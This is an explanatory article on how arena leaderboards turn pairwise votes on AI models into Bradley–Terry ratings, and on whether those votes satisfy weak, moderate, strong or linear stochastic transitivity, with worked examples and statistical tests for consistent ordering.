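# Stochastic transitivity tests on pairwise comparisons of AI models, and whether arena ratings measure a single quantity

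## What does an arena rating assume about the models it ranks?

An arena rating is a single number that summarises people's votes comparing one AI model's answers with those of other models. A visitor to a website asks a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one, without an answer key. A statistical procedure turns many such votes into a rating for each model, and the leaderboard lists the models in order of rating. Some evaluations use a language model as the judge instead of a visitor.

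The best-known platform of this kind is Arena. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a UC Berkeley research project under the research collective LMSYS. It moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), and was called LMArena until it announced its present name on 28 January 2026. In June 2026 the company reported 82 million votes since its launch. The conference organiser AI Engineer repeats this figure in its profile *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. By October Arena claimed tens of millions of visitors a month, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

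### One battle, from prompt to vote

A comparison, which the platform calls a battle, starts with a prompt the visitor writes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the platform in the paper *Chatbot Arena*, set no questions in advance because they wanted prompts that reflect real use. Two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or continues the conversation until one model seems better. Visitors who still can't choose can vote "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote (Arena, *How It Works*), and votes from people who already knew the names do not count towards the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*).

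Chiang and colleagues chose to have visitors compare answers rather than mark each one out of ten, because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to mark by the same standard. Two people might give the same answer a seven and a nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

The chance that people prefer model A's answer to model B's depends on the population of prompts and voters, so it can change when that population changes, even if neither model does. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists filters that keep some votes off the leaderboard. They target prompts meant to make a model reveal its identity, frequently repeated prompts, and users whose votes look arbitrary. The remaining votes are cast in different circumstances. People can vote several times in one session, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes are the first in their session.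 Since May 2026, Arena has also counted battles that it inserts into ordinary one-to-one chats, and these battles bring longer and harder prompts.

### How votes become ratings

This chance is the win probability, written P(A,B) for A over B. A win probability of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to one. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.41 in this example. It is zero for an even contest, and swapping the two models flips its sign.

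Arena computes its vote-based ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. (Some newer leaderboards, such as the one for agents, draw on other signals besides votes.) Bradley–Terry gives each AI model one number, its strength s, and equates the log-odds of a contest with the difference between two strengths:

logit P(A,B) = s_A − s_B

The logit function turns a probability into log-odds. Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry equation for chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

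Strengths in this form are small numbers, so leaderboards print them on the scale Arpad Elo made familiar in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of natural log-odds is then about 174 points. A 100-point lead means odds of 1.78 to one (the fourth root of ten), or a win probability of about 64%. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the platform's open-source ranking code, includes a sample leaderboard with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,061. On the Elo scale, that 63-point gap means Pro wins 59% of the votes between them. Arena has described the conversion as multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000. It calls this cosmetic, which is fair, but a 400-point lead then means odds of ten to one only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms, it would mean odds of 2.7 to one.

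Chatbot Arena at first used Elo's method as well as his scale. Unlike a Bradley–Terry fit, that method processes votes one at a time. After each vote, model A's rating changes by c × (S − P), where c sets the size of the step, P is A's win probability under the current ratings, and S is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if A loses. With c at 10, a model that leads its opponent by 100 points gains 3.6 points if it wins and drops 6.4 if it loses. Because the updates are sequential, recent votes count more than older ones, and the same votes in a different order give different ratings.

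A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once to find the strengths that make the recorded results most probable, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds such a fit to its Elo ratings for this reason. Chiang and colleagues switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry because its coefficients are better for statistical estimation. Elo-style ratings never settle on final values, as Arena concedes in its account of the two methods. This is useful if the contestants or the voters keep changing, but it is a drawback if each model has one fixed strength to estimate.

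If every vote has a winner and carries equal weight, the fitted strengths depend only on how often each pair of models met and how many votes each model won in total. Hamilton and colleagues list this property among those from which one can derive Bradley–Terry. Suppose the data include one vote for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A. Reversing all three takes one win from each model and gives it another, so the totals and the ratings stay the same. One therefore can't tell from the ratings whether votes tend to form cycles like this, and has to check the results for each pair.

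### What the ratings imply about pairs that never met

Suppose voters have compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 0.8 for B over C, which are win probabilities of 60% and 69%. The Bradley–Terry model treats log-odds as differences in strength, so A's strength exceeds C's by 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the model predicts that A would win 77% of the votes against C. Additivity is this property that log-odds add up along any chain of comparisons.

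Additivity and Bradley–Terry are the same assumption. Each model's strength s can be defined as its log-odds against any chosen reference model R. If log-odds add, then the log-odds of A over B equal those of A over R plus those of R over B, and that sum is s_A − s_B, as Bradley–Terry requires. Hamilton and colleagues give a longer derivation, which they trace to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

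Individual votes can still form a circle. If three people each judge a different pair from the example, there is about a 9.6% chance that they will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The opposite circle is equally likely. Bradley–Terry requires this equality for every three models, which makes it much stricter than the conditions that require only a consistent order.

Hamilton and colleagues retell a 1983 argument by Thomas Jech for expecting votes to behave this way. When A and C have been compared only through B, Jech scores a win for A if A beats B and B beats C, a win for C if both results go the other way, and nothing otherwise. With the numbers above, the first outcome has probability 0.41 and the second 0.12, and the ratio is 3.3 to one, exactly the odds that additivity gives. Jech thought this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and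 colleagues rightly call "a little bold". His method is a sensible way to score an indirect comparison, but people who see A and C side by side may not vote accordingly. For example, A may have beaten B on layout and B may have beaten C on accuracy, and neither fact settles how people will choose between A and C.

### The zero point, ties and style

Bradley–Terry does not determine a zero point for ratings. Adding 50 points to every model's rating changes no predicted win probability, because the equation uses only the differences between ratings. Whoever fits the ratings must therefore choose a zero point by convention. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's strength to 0, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) mentions the alternative of making all strengths sum to zero. A rating of 1,124 can't be used to predict how a model would fare against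 an opponent without the opponent's rating on the same scale.

The equation also doesn't account for ties. An analyst can drop ties, count each as half a win for both sides, or extend the model to predict them, and the choice affects the ratings. If A wins 50 of 100 votes, B wins 30 and 20 are ties, dropping the ties gives A 62.5% of the votes and an 89-point lead. Counting them as half wins gives A 60% and a 70-point lead. Half wins move every contest towards even, especially for the pairs with the most ties, so they can disturb additivity among votes that would otherwise show it. *Prompt Perturbation* describes half wins as a common heuristic, citing the Chatbot Arena paper as its example, and favours models that include ties explicitly.

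Two standard models account for ties. Rao and Kupper (1967) added a threshold that makes a tie likely when two contestants are close. Davidson (1970) made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two contestants' merits, where a merit is e raised to the strength. The difference matters when ties are dropped before testing, because the remaining votes follow Bradley–Terry exactly under Davidson's model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that this does not hold under Rao and Kupper's model.

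The discrepancy can be small, though. Suppose a third of the votes between equal models are ties, and A, B and C have the strengths from the earlier example. In Rao and Kupper's model, the decisive votes then have log-odds of about 1.56 for A over C, while the log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to 1.59. It would take a lot of votes to detect that difference.

It is harder to decide what a tie means. A visitor may choose a tie because they find both answers equally good or because they find both useless, and none of these treatments separates the two cases. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, 2025) recommends that arena-style rating systems reconsider how they interpret draws.

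Style control is an addition to the same equation. Voters may favour long or heavily formatted answers whatever their content, and LMSYS (2024) responded by controlling for the length of each answer and its counts of headers, bold passages and list items. With one such feature x the equation becomes:

logit P(A,B) = s_A − s_B + β(x_A − x_B)

Here x_A is the value of the feature in A's answer, and the fit estimates β, the advantage that the feature brings, from all the votes. Each additional feature adds another term. The strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers matched in style. Arena has since corrected for other biases in the same way. In the battles it inserts into chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when they came from the same organisation as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation.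 In May 2026 it added a term for each of these biases.

Style control can reorder a leaderboard, but the model is still additive. If A's answers always have the same length, then βx_A is a constant, and s_A + βx_A is still a single number for A. The equation uses the same β for every pair, so it cannot represent a preference for length that is strong when A is compared with B and weak when A is compared with C.

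### More win probabilities than strengths

A leaderboard of K models has K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with its own win probability. Bradley–Terry must reproduce all these probabilities from K strengths, only K−1 of which are free because one is fixed to set the scale's zero. With two models, there is one probability and one free strength, so Bradley–Terry fits any votes perfectly. With three models, there are three probabilities and two free strengths, so the probabilities must satisfy one constraint. With fifty models, roughly the number in Chiang and colleagues' data, there are 1,225 probabilities and 49 free strengths, so there are 1,176 constraints.

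The surplus is what makes the assumption testable. If A and C do finally meet and A takes 65% of the votes where additivity requires 77%, no choice of three strengths will reproduce all three results, and with enough votes chance ceases to be a plausible excuse. (In practice the site shows some pairs far more often than others, so the evidence on many of the constraints is thin.)

The error margins on a leaderboard cannot replace such a test. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each rating and uses the intervals to derive a rank spread, the best and worst ranks a model could plausibly hold. Both reflect how much the ratings might change with a different sample of votes. Chiang and colleagues note that their method gives valid intervals in large samples even when Bradley–Terry is false, because the fit then converges on the strengths that best approximate the actual win probabilities.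 The interval of 13 points around Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating of 1,124 therefore doesn't rule out win probabilities that no set of strengths could produce.

Votes can therefore be used, in principle, to test whether one number per model accounts for every comparison. If it does, the models are unidimensional as far as the voters are concerned, meaning that they differ in only one respect. Whether that number is an amount of something, as a length is, is a separate question. Lengths are amounts because the difference in length between two rods can equal the difference between two others, and laying rods end to end adds their lengths. If Bradley–Terry holds, a gap of 100 points stands for the same odds anywhere on the leaderboard, but it may not stand for the same amount of any trait that the models possess.

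## What do weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity each require?

Once the results of A against B and B against C are known, Bradley–Terry allows only one result between A and C, which in the earlier example was A winning 77% of the votes. Someone who only wants to rank the models needs less, because A belongs above C at any figure above 50%. The stochastic transitivity conditions are looser requirements of this kind. Economists and psychologists developed them from the 1950s onwards to describe people who don't always choose the same option when given the same choice twice.

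"Taller than" is a transitive relation: if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. Votes are less consistent, since the better model can still lose some battles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore defined a person as preferring x to y if they choose x more than half the time. We can then ask whether preference in this sense is transitive and how large the majorities have to be.

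### Four conditions and one example

Suppose A wins at least half its votes against B, and B wins at least half its votes against C. Three of the conditions set a minimum for A's win probability against C:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) ≥ 1/2
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) ≥ the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C)
- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) ≥ the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C)

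Linear stochastic transitivity is a condition on all the win probabilities together. It requires one strength s per model and one strictly increasing function F, the link function, such that every pair satisfies

P(A,B) = F(s_A − s_B)

Bradley–Terry is the case where F is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability.

In the example, A beats B 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.4) and B beats C 69% of the time (log-odds of 0.8). A must therefore beat C at least 50% of the time under the weak condition, 60% under the moderate one and 69% under the strong one. The table gives five possible results.

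| Log-odds of A over C | A's win probability | Most demanding condition met |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 77% | Additivity, as in Bradley–Terry |
| 0.9 | 71% | Strong, but not additive in log-odds |
| 0.6 | 65% | Moderate |
| 0.2 | 55% | Weak |
| −0.2 | 45% | None |

The last row is a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A with 55% of the votes. Each form of transitivity sets a minimum for A's share of the votes against C, but no maximum. If A won 95%, strong transitivity would hold, although Bradley–Terry's prediction would be as far off as it is when A wins 55%.

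Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity because the larger of two probabilities is at least as large as the smaller. Moderate implies weak because both probabilities are assumed to be at least one half.

Linear transitivity implies strong transitivity for any increasing F, whether or not it is logistic. Two models of equal strength must each win half the time, so F is one half at zero. If A wins at least half its votes against B, and B wins at least half its votes against C, then A is at least as strong as B, and B is at least as strong as C. The gap in strength between A and C is the sum of these two gaps. Neither is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either. Since F is increasing, A's win probability against C is at least as large as A's against B and B's against C.

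The same argument covers any other link function. The best-known alternative to the logistic is the normal curve, which comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work in the 1920s. With the normal curve, A would have to win 77.2% of the votes against C instead of 76.9%. A different link function might fit votes that violate additivity in log-odds, but no link function can fit votes that violate strong transitivity.

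### Weak transitivity gives a ranking

Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, describes the weak condition in terms of a ranking. Place one item at or above another whenever it wins at least half of their comparisons. Weak transitivity holds exactly when this rule produces a ranking, possibly with ties. No chain of majority wins, however long, can then lead back to its starting point. (How much voting it takes to establish this is a statistical question, and the main subject of Toyoda's paper.)

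The condition has to hold for every ordering of the three models, so an exact draw between A and C would violate it in the example. C would win half its votes against A, and A wins 60% against B, so the condition would require C to win at least half against B, but C wins only 31%.

Weak transitivity hardly constrains the margins. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) points out that if A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, weak transitivity still allows A to beat C just 51% of the time.

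### Moderate transitivity adds distances

He and Natenzon's main result is that moderate transitivity holds exactly when one can write every win probability as

P(A,B) = F((s_A − s_B) / d(A,B))

Here F is strictly increasing and treats the two sides alike, s is what economists call utility, and d(A,B) is a distance between the two items. The distance is the same in both directions, is zero only from an item to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Henry Halff proposed the formula in 1976 and showed that it implies moderate transitivity. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon proved the converse.

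A greater distance d moves the win probability closer to 50%. If F is logistic, the log-odds equal the difference in strength multiplied by 1/d. Here 1/d is the pair's decisiveness, which is how steeply its win odds rise with the difference in strength. Bradley–Terry assumes the same decisiveness for all pairs.

Suppose A, B and C in the example have strengths of 1.2, 0.8 and 0, and B is at a distance of 1 from both A and C. With a logistic F, the log-odds are then 0.4 for A over B and 0.8 for B over C, as the example requires. For A to win 65% of the votes against C, the log-odds must be about 0.6, so the strength gap of 1.2 has to be divided by a distance of 2, the largest the triangle inequality allows. For A to win only 55%, the distance would have to be 6, which is impossible because A and C are each at a distance of 1 from B.

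Choosing other strengths and distances would not help. By the triangle inequality, A's gap over C, divided by their distance, is at least the sum of the two smaller gaps (A over B and B over C) divided by the sum of their distances. The latter fraction always lies between the gap-to-distance ratios of those two pairs, so A's probability of beating C can't be less than the lower of the win probabilities for A against B and B against C.

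It also follows that A's win rate against C can equal the lower of the other two win rates only if all three are equal. He and Natenzon therefore use a slightly stricter version of moderate transitivity, which excludes a result of exactly 60% in the example. They note that no finite amount of data could distinguish the two versions.

Votes do not determine the strengths and distances uniquely, but they do determine how some of them compare. In the case where A wins 65% of its votes against C, A beats B but does worse than B against C, so the moderate formula requires A to be further from C than B is.

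Distances of this kind can come from noise that two items share. In a general version of Thurstone's model, each item's value fluctuates from one judgement to the next, and people choose whichever item seems better at that moment. The distance between two items is the standard deviation of the difference between their values. If the items are much alike, their values rise and fall together, so the difference barely fluctuates and the item that is slightly better on average wins most of the time.

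Moderate transitivity becomes more restrictive relative to weak transitivity as the number of items grows. For three items in a known order, the three win probabilities can be ordered by size in six ways if no two are equal. Weak transitivity allows all six orderings, and moderate transitivity excludes the two in which the contest between the top and bottom items is the closest. He and Natenzon calculated that moderate transitivity allows less than a quarter of the orderings for four items and less than one in seventeen for five. The share goes to zero as items are added.

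### Strong transitivity gives one scale, but not differences

In 1969 Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved that strong transitivity is equivalent to a property called simple scalability. This means that each item has one value and that

P(A,B) = F(s_A, s_B)

where F rises with A's value and falls with B's. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, explains the connection by placing the items along a single scale. If B lies between A and C, then A and C are at least as far apart as either is from B, so the choice between them should be at least as lopsided.

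The equivalence needs two qualifications, and He and Natenzon include both in their statement of it. First, no win probability may be 0 or 1. Second, if A beats B and B beats C by strict majorities, A's win probability against C must be strictly larger than the win probabilities in those two contests. If A won exactly 69% of its votes against C, the plain version of strong transitivity would hold but simple scalability would not, because A's value is higher than B's and A would have to do better against C than B's 69%.

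Under strong transitivity, if A beats B, then A does at least as well as B against every other model on the leaderboard. This holds whether the third model ranks above, between or below A and B. In the example, B wins 69% of its votes against C. If A wins 71% against C, it beats B head to head and also does better than B against C. If A wins 65%, it still beats B head to head but is less likely than B to beat C, even though the ranking of the three models is consistent.

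Simple scalability is weaker than linear transitivity, because F may use the two values in any way that respects their order and need not depend on the difference between them. Three models are too few to tell the two conditions apart. If A wins 60% of its votes against B and 71% against C, and B wins 69% against C, we can set the gap in strength to 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C. Any rising curve that passes through 60% at 1, 69% at 2 and 71% at 3 can then serve as the link function, so these results also fit linear transitivity.

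The problem can appear when a fourth model is added. Suppose D gets 45% of the votes against C, 25% against B and 20% against A. Strong transitivity holds for every three of the four models. But A gets 60% against B and C gets only 55% against D, so under linear transitivity the gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D. Adding the gap between B and C to each shows that A must be further above C than B is above D. A should therefore do better against C than B does against D, but A gets 71% and B gets 75%. No link function can fix this, because the argument uses only the order of the probabilities. In 1958, Gérard Debreu turned comparisons of this sort into a general condition for comparing differences.

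### Tversky's gambles

Tversky wanted to know whether he could get people to reliably violate even weak transitivity. Earlier experiments on preferences had found no significant violations. He suspected this was partly because nobody had designed the options using a theory of how violations might arise.

His theory was that people ignore small differences on the attribute that matters most to them. He offered five gambles, each with a single prize. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and had a probability 1/24 higher, down to gamble e, which paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Participants saw the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Someone who ignores these small differences will choose the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, preferring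 a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference in probability between a and e is too large to miss, so the same person may well prefer e to a.

Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One participant preferred a to b 75% of the time, b to c 85%, c to d 80% and d to e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and a statistical test rejected weak transitivity for five of them at the 5% level. The participants didn't notice, and most of those he interviewed said that people are transitive and ought to be.

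Tversky designed the gambles to produce such cycles and selected the people most likely to show them, so the experiment doesn't measure how common they are. He said explicitly that this wasn't his question. When he gave the same gambles to 36 other students in a single session, 13 met the selection criterion, but only six did when the steps in probability were larger. Cycles can therefore depend on how closely the options are spaced.

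The same could happen with votes on language models. Each model in a series might be slightly more accurate than the one before it and slightly worse at laying out its answers. Voters who overlook small differences in accuracy would prefer the better-looking answer when comparing neighboring models, but might choose the more accurate one when comparing the first model with the last.

Tversky also proved a more general result about people who compare two items attribute by attribute, use an increasing function to convert each difference into an advantage for one item, and add up the advantages. If there are three or more attributes, their preferences are transitive across all possible items only if every function is linear. In that case, the method is equivalent to giving each item a total score and comparing the totals. If they discount small differences, or give no extra weight to differences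 beyond a certain size, their preferences will form a cycle over some set of items, but the models on a particular leaderboard may not include such a set.

### Near-copies and strong transitivity

A 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, cited by He and Natenzon, found frequent violations of strong transitivity but only a few exceptions to the weak and moderate forms.

In 1958 the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen gave a reason to expect this, and a well-known version of his example comes from the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and picks each half the time. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except that it has a bell. The child would always take the bicycle with the bell over the one without it, but still can't decide between that bicycle and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to pick the bicycle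 with the bell over the pony every time. Moderate transitivity would require the child to pick it at least half the time.

Tversky and Russo found the same pattern with rectangles. They asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles and recorded hundreds of decisions. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates chose it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. The two equal rectangles each won half the time against each other, so strong transitivity would have required the larger one to win at least 85% of the time against both. The inmates were judging a single quantity, area, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree about what is better.

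Female túngara frogs also showed this pattern in an experiment by Lea and Ryan (2015), which He and Natenzon also discuss. Choosing between recorded mating calls, the frogs preferred call B to call A 63% of the time and A to C 84% of the time, but B to C only 69% of the time. This satisfies moderate transitivity but falls well short of the 84% that strong transitivity requires.

Such results can also have explanations other than resemblance between items. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) discusses an experiment in which people judged which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B every time and B beat C 67% of the time, but A beat C only 70% of the time. Bower and Balzano suggest that people judge each pair by whichever features stand out in it, so the basis of the comparison changes from pair to pair.

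A violation can also arise from pooling people with different tastes, as arena votes do. In data that Si reanalysed, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. These figures violate strong transitivity, yet Si shows that perfectly consistent people could have produced them. This would happen if 58% of people always ranked KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks; 23% ranked fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's; 16% ranked fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat; and 3% ranked KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

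Pooling can even produce a majority cycle, a result known as Condorcet's paradox (1785). If a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

### Luce's choice axiom and Debreu's recordings

Under R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on which other items are available. For choices between two items, the axiom implies the product rule, which is Bradley–Terry's requirement that a circle of votes (A over B, B over C, C over A) be as likely as its reverse. Luce showed that if no win probability is 0 or 1, the product rule alone implies the Bradley–Terry equation.

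Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960 with an example about music recordings, which later authors retold with a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose listeners split evenly between a recording of a symphony and a recording of a string quartet. A shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the symphony. Luce's axiom requires even odds between the quartet and each symphony recording, so each of the three must get a third of the choices. But people would probably choose the piece first, so half would still take the quartet and the other half would split between the two symphony recordings. The odds of the first symphony recording against the quartet would then fall from even to one to two.

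In this version of the example, choices between any two recordings split evenly, so additivity holds for pairs but the axiom fails for the menu of three. Additivity also fails for pairs once one recording of the symphony is slightly better than the other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) explains why. The two recordings have almost everything in common, so even a small advantage is easy to hear, and the better recording beats the other by a wider margin than their results against the quartet would imply. The choice between the quartet and either symphony recording is a matter of taste. The case where A wins 65% of its votes against C fits this account if A is the quartet and B and C are the two symphony recordings.

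Language models also come in families of near-copies, which is why Bakshi and colleagues looked for this effect among versions of the same model. An ordinary battle offers only two answers, so arena votes can violate the product rule but can't show whether adding a third answer would change the odds between the first two.

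## How can votes be tested for a consistent order of models?

The transitivity conditions apply to win probabilities, which votes only estimate. With 100 votes on two evenly matched models, each model's share has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A model that would win 52% of the votes in the long run therefore often wins fewer than half of 100 votes. As a result, the observed majorities can form a cycle even if the win probabilities are transitive.

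Suppose three models are exactly equal and each pair gets one vote. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes form a cycle, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. If the models differ, more votes make false cycles rarer. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 54%, as Bradley–Terry predicts from the first two rates. The majorities will form a cycle about 14% of the time with 100 votes per pair, and about 1% of the time with 1,000. But a leaderboard of 50 models has 19,600 sets of three, so a few cycles among closely matched models can be expected.

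### Counting circular triads

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a test that counts cycles. It takes one choice between every two items and looks for circular triads, which are sets of three items that each beat one of the other two. The count depends only on how many wins each item has. If three items don't form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two, and an item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 sets of three. Subtracting these from all the sets of three among K items leaves the number of circular triads:

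T = K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

The test starts from the null hypothesis that every choice is a coin toss. If that were true, a quarter of the sets of three would be circular on average, so a much lower count is evidence that the choices follow some order. The coefficient of consistency, which ranges from zero to one, is one minus the ratio of T to its largest possible value. That value is K(K² − 4)/24 if K is even and K(K² − 1)/24 if K is odd.

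R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* reproduces Kendall and Babington Smith's data on a dog that chose between six foods. Meat and chocolate won four choices each, biscuit, pear and cheese won two each, and apple won one. The number of circular triads, T, is therefore 20 − 15 = 5 out of a possible 8, and the coefficient of consistency is 0.375. The documentation describes this as "moderate consistency", which overstates the consistency, because random choices would also produce five circular triads on average.

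Four of the dog's five circular triads involve the same choice, apple over meat. Slater (1961) argued for counting inconsistent responses instead of circular triads. Reversing the choice of apple over meat and one of the choices among biscuit, pear and cheese would give a perfect ranking, so the dog made only two inconsistent choices. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) point out in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* that the two measures can disagree about which of two sets of choices is less consistent.

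For a leaderboard, the bigger problem is the null hypothesis that choices are coin tosses. Voters don't choose that way between the best model and the worst, so with a wide enough range of models, the test will reject the hypothesis whether or not three models near the top form a cycle. The test also needs a single winner for each pair, and if we use the majority winner, a 51% majority counts as much as a 95% one.

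Some studies of preference have used coin tossing differently, concluding that people are intransitive only if their choices contain more cycles than chance would produce. Regenwetter and colleagues object that this test is far too lenient when there are many items. With ten items, only about one in ten million possible sets of pairwise choices forms a consistent ranking, so people could be intransitive nearly all the time and still pass.

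### Testing for violations

A more direct approach makes weak transitivity the null hypothesis and tests it against the votes, usually with a likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood of a set of win probabilities is the chance that they would produce the recorded votes. The test compares the highest likelihood that any win probabilities can achieve with the highest that weakly transitive ones can achieve. The test statistic is twice the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second.

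If the observed majorities already give a ranking, the statistic is zero and no test is needed. Suppose instead that A wins 56% of 300 votes against B, B wins 58% of 300 against C, and C wins 52% of 300 against A. The smallest change that breaks the cycle is to lower C's share against A to 50% or just below. The statistic is roughly the square of that change, measured in standard errors. The standard error is 2.9 points, so a 2-point change gives a statistic of only about 0.5.

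Statisticians normally compare a likelihood-ratio statistic with a chi-square distribution, but this doesn't work when the null hypothesis consists of inequalities. Suppose A and C are exactly even, while A nearly always beats B and B nearly always beats C. Half the time, A will get more votes than C and the statistic will be zero. The other half, the statistic will follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The correct distribution is a mixture of the two, called a chi-bar-square distribution. For three models, the statistic must exceed 2.71 to reject weak transitivity at the 5% level, whereas the ordinary chi-square distribution would require 3.84.

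Tversky knew that the ordinary theory didn't apply to his gambles, but his correction for this was wrong. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, worked out how to test conditions of this kind by maximum likelihood. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, only one of Tversky's violations of weak transitivity remained significant when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data with an appropriate distribution. The evidence from the best-known demonstration of intransitive choice is therefore much weaker than Tversky's own tests suggested.

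Regenwetter and colleagues also criticise the common shortcut of testing each pair separately against 50%, which raises the chance of a false positive. They likewise object to looking for one particular cycle and treating its absence as support for transitivity. Five items have 1,024 possible combinations of majorities, of which only 120 are rankings, so ruling out one cycle leaves 903 other ways to be intransitive. A proper test has to consider all the pairs and all the possible rankings together.

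They applied such a test to 18 people who each chose between gambles from three sets of five, giving 54 data sets. Three data sets violated weak transitivity at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Counting cycles would have been misleading here too, because two of these three each had two majority cycles of three gambles, while three other data sets each had four such cycles and still fitted weak transitivity well.

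Regenwetter and colleagues would rather not use weak transitivity to judge individuals at all. As Condorcet's paradox shows, a mixture of consistent rankings can produce a majority cycle, and one person's ranking may change from one occasion to the next. They prefer to test whether some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. For three models, such a mixture exists exactly when

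1 ≤ P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2

A cycle in which each model beats the next 60% of the time passes, because the sum is 1.8, which is below the limit of 2. In He and Natenzon's example, A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and A beats C 51% of the time. This fails because C beats A 49% of the time, which brings the sum to 2.39. No mixture of consistent voters could produce these results, because at least 90% of them would prefer both A to B and B to C, and would therefore prefer A to C. This condition tests whether each voter could be consistent, whereas weak transitivity tests whether the majorities rank the models.

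### Why a pass proves little

A test may fail to reject weak transitivity because there are too few votes to show a violation, so a non-significant result is not evidence that weak transitivity holds. Suppose three models form a real cycle in which each beats the next 55% of the time. With 300 votes on each pair, the test at the 5% level detects the cycle only about one time in seven, because all three observed majorities must be large enough. With ten votes on each pair, the test would almost never detect the cycle.

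Toyoda therefore reverses the hypotheses. In his test, published in September 2026, the null hypothesis is that weak transitivity fails, and rejecting it verifies that the models have a consistent order. With enough votes, models without such an order wrongly pass the test at the 5% level at most about 5% of the time.

To compute the statistic, take three models and write their shares in a circle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Weak transitivity fails if all three win probabilities are at least one half or all three are at most one half, unless all three are exactly one half. For a share x based on n votes, the cost of moving it to one half is

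D(x) = 2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))]

This value is approximately the square of the number of standard errors between x and one half. The test adds up the values for the shares above one half and, separately, for the shares below it. The smaller total is the statistic for these three models, because it measures the smallest change in the shares that would make weak transitivity fail. The statistic for the whole leaderboard, T, is the smallest of these statistics over all sets of three models.

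Suppose each pair has 300 votes, and A wins 56% against B, B wins 58% against C, and C wins 38% against A. Moving the first two shares down to 50% gives 4.33 + 7.71 = 12.04, and moving the last one up to 50% gives 17.45. The statistic is the smaller value, 12.04. It exceeds the critical values at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels (2.95, 4.23 and 7.29), so these votes verify weak transitivity even at the 1% level.

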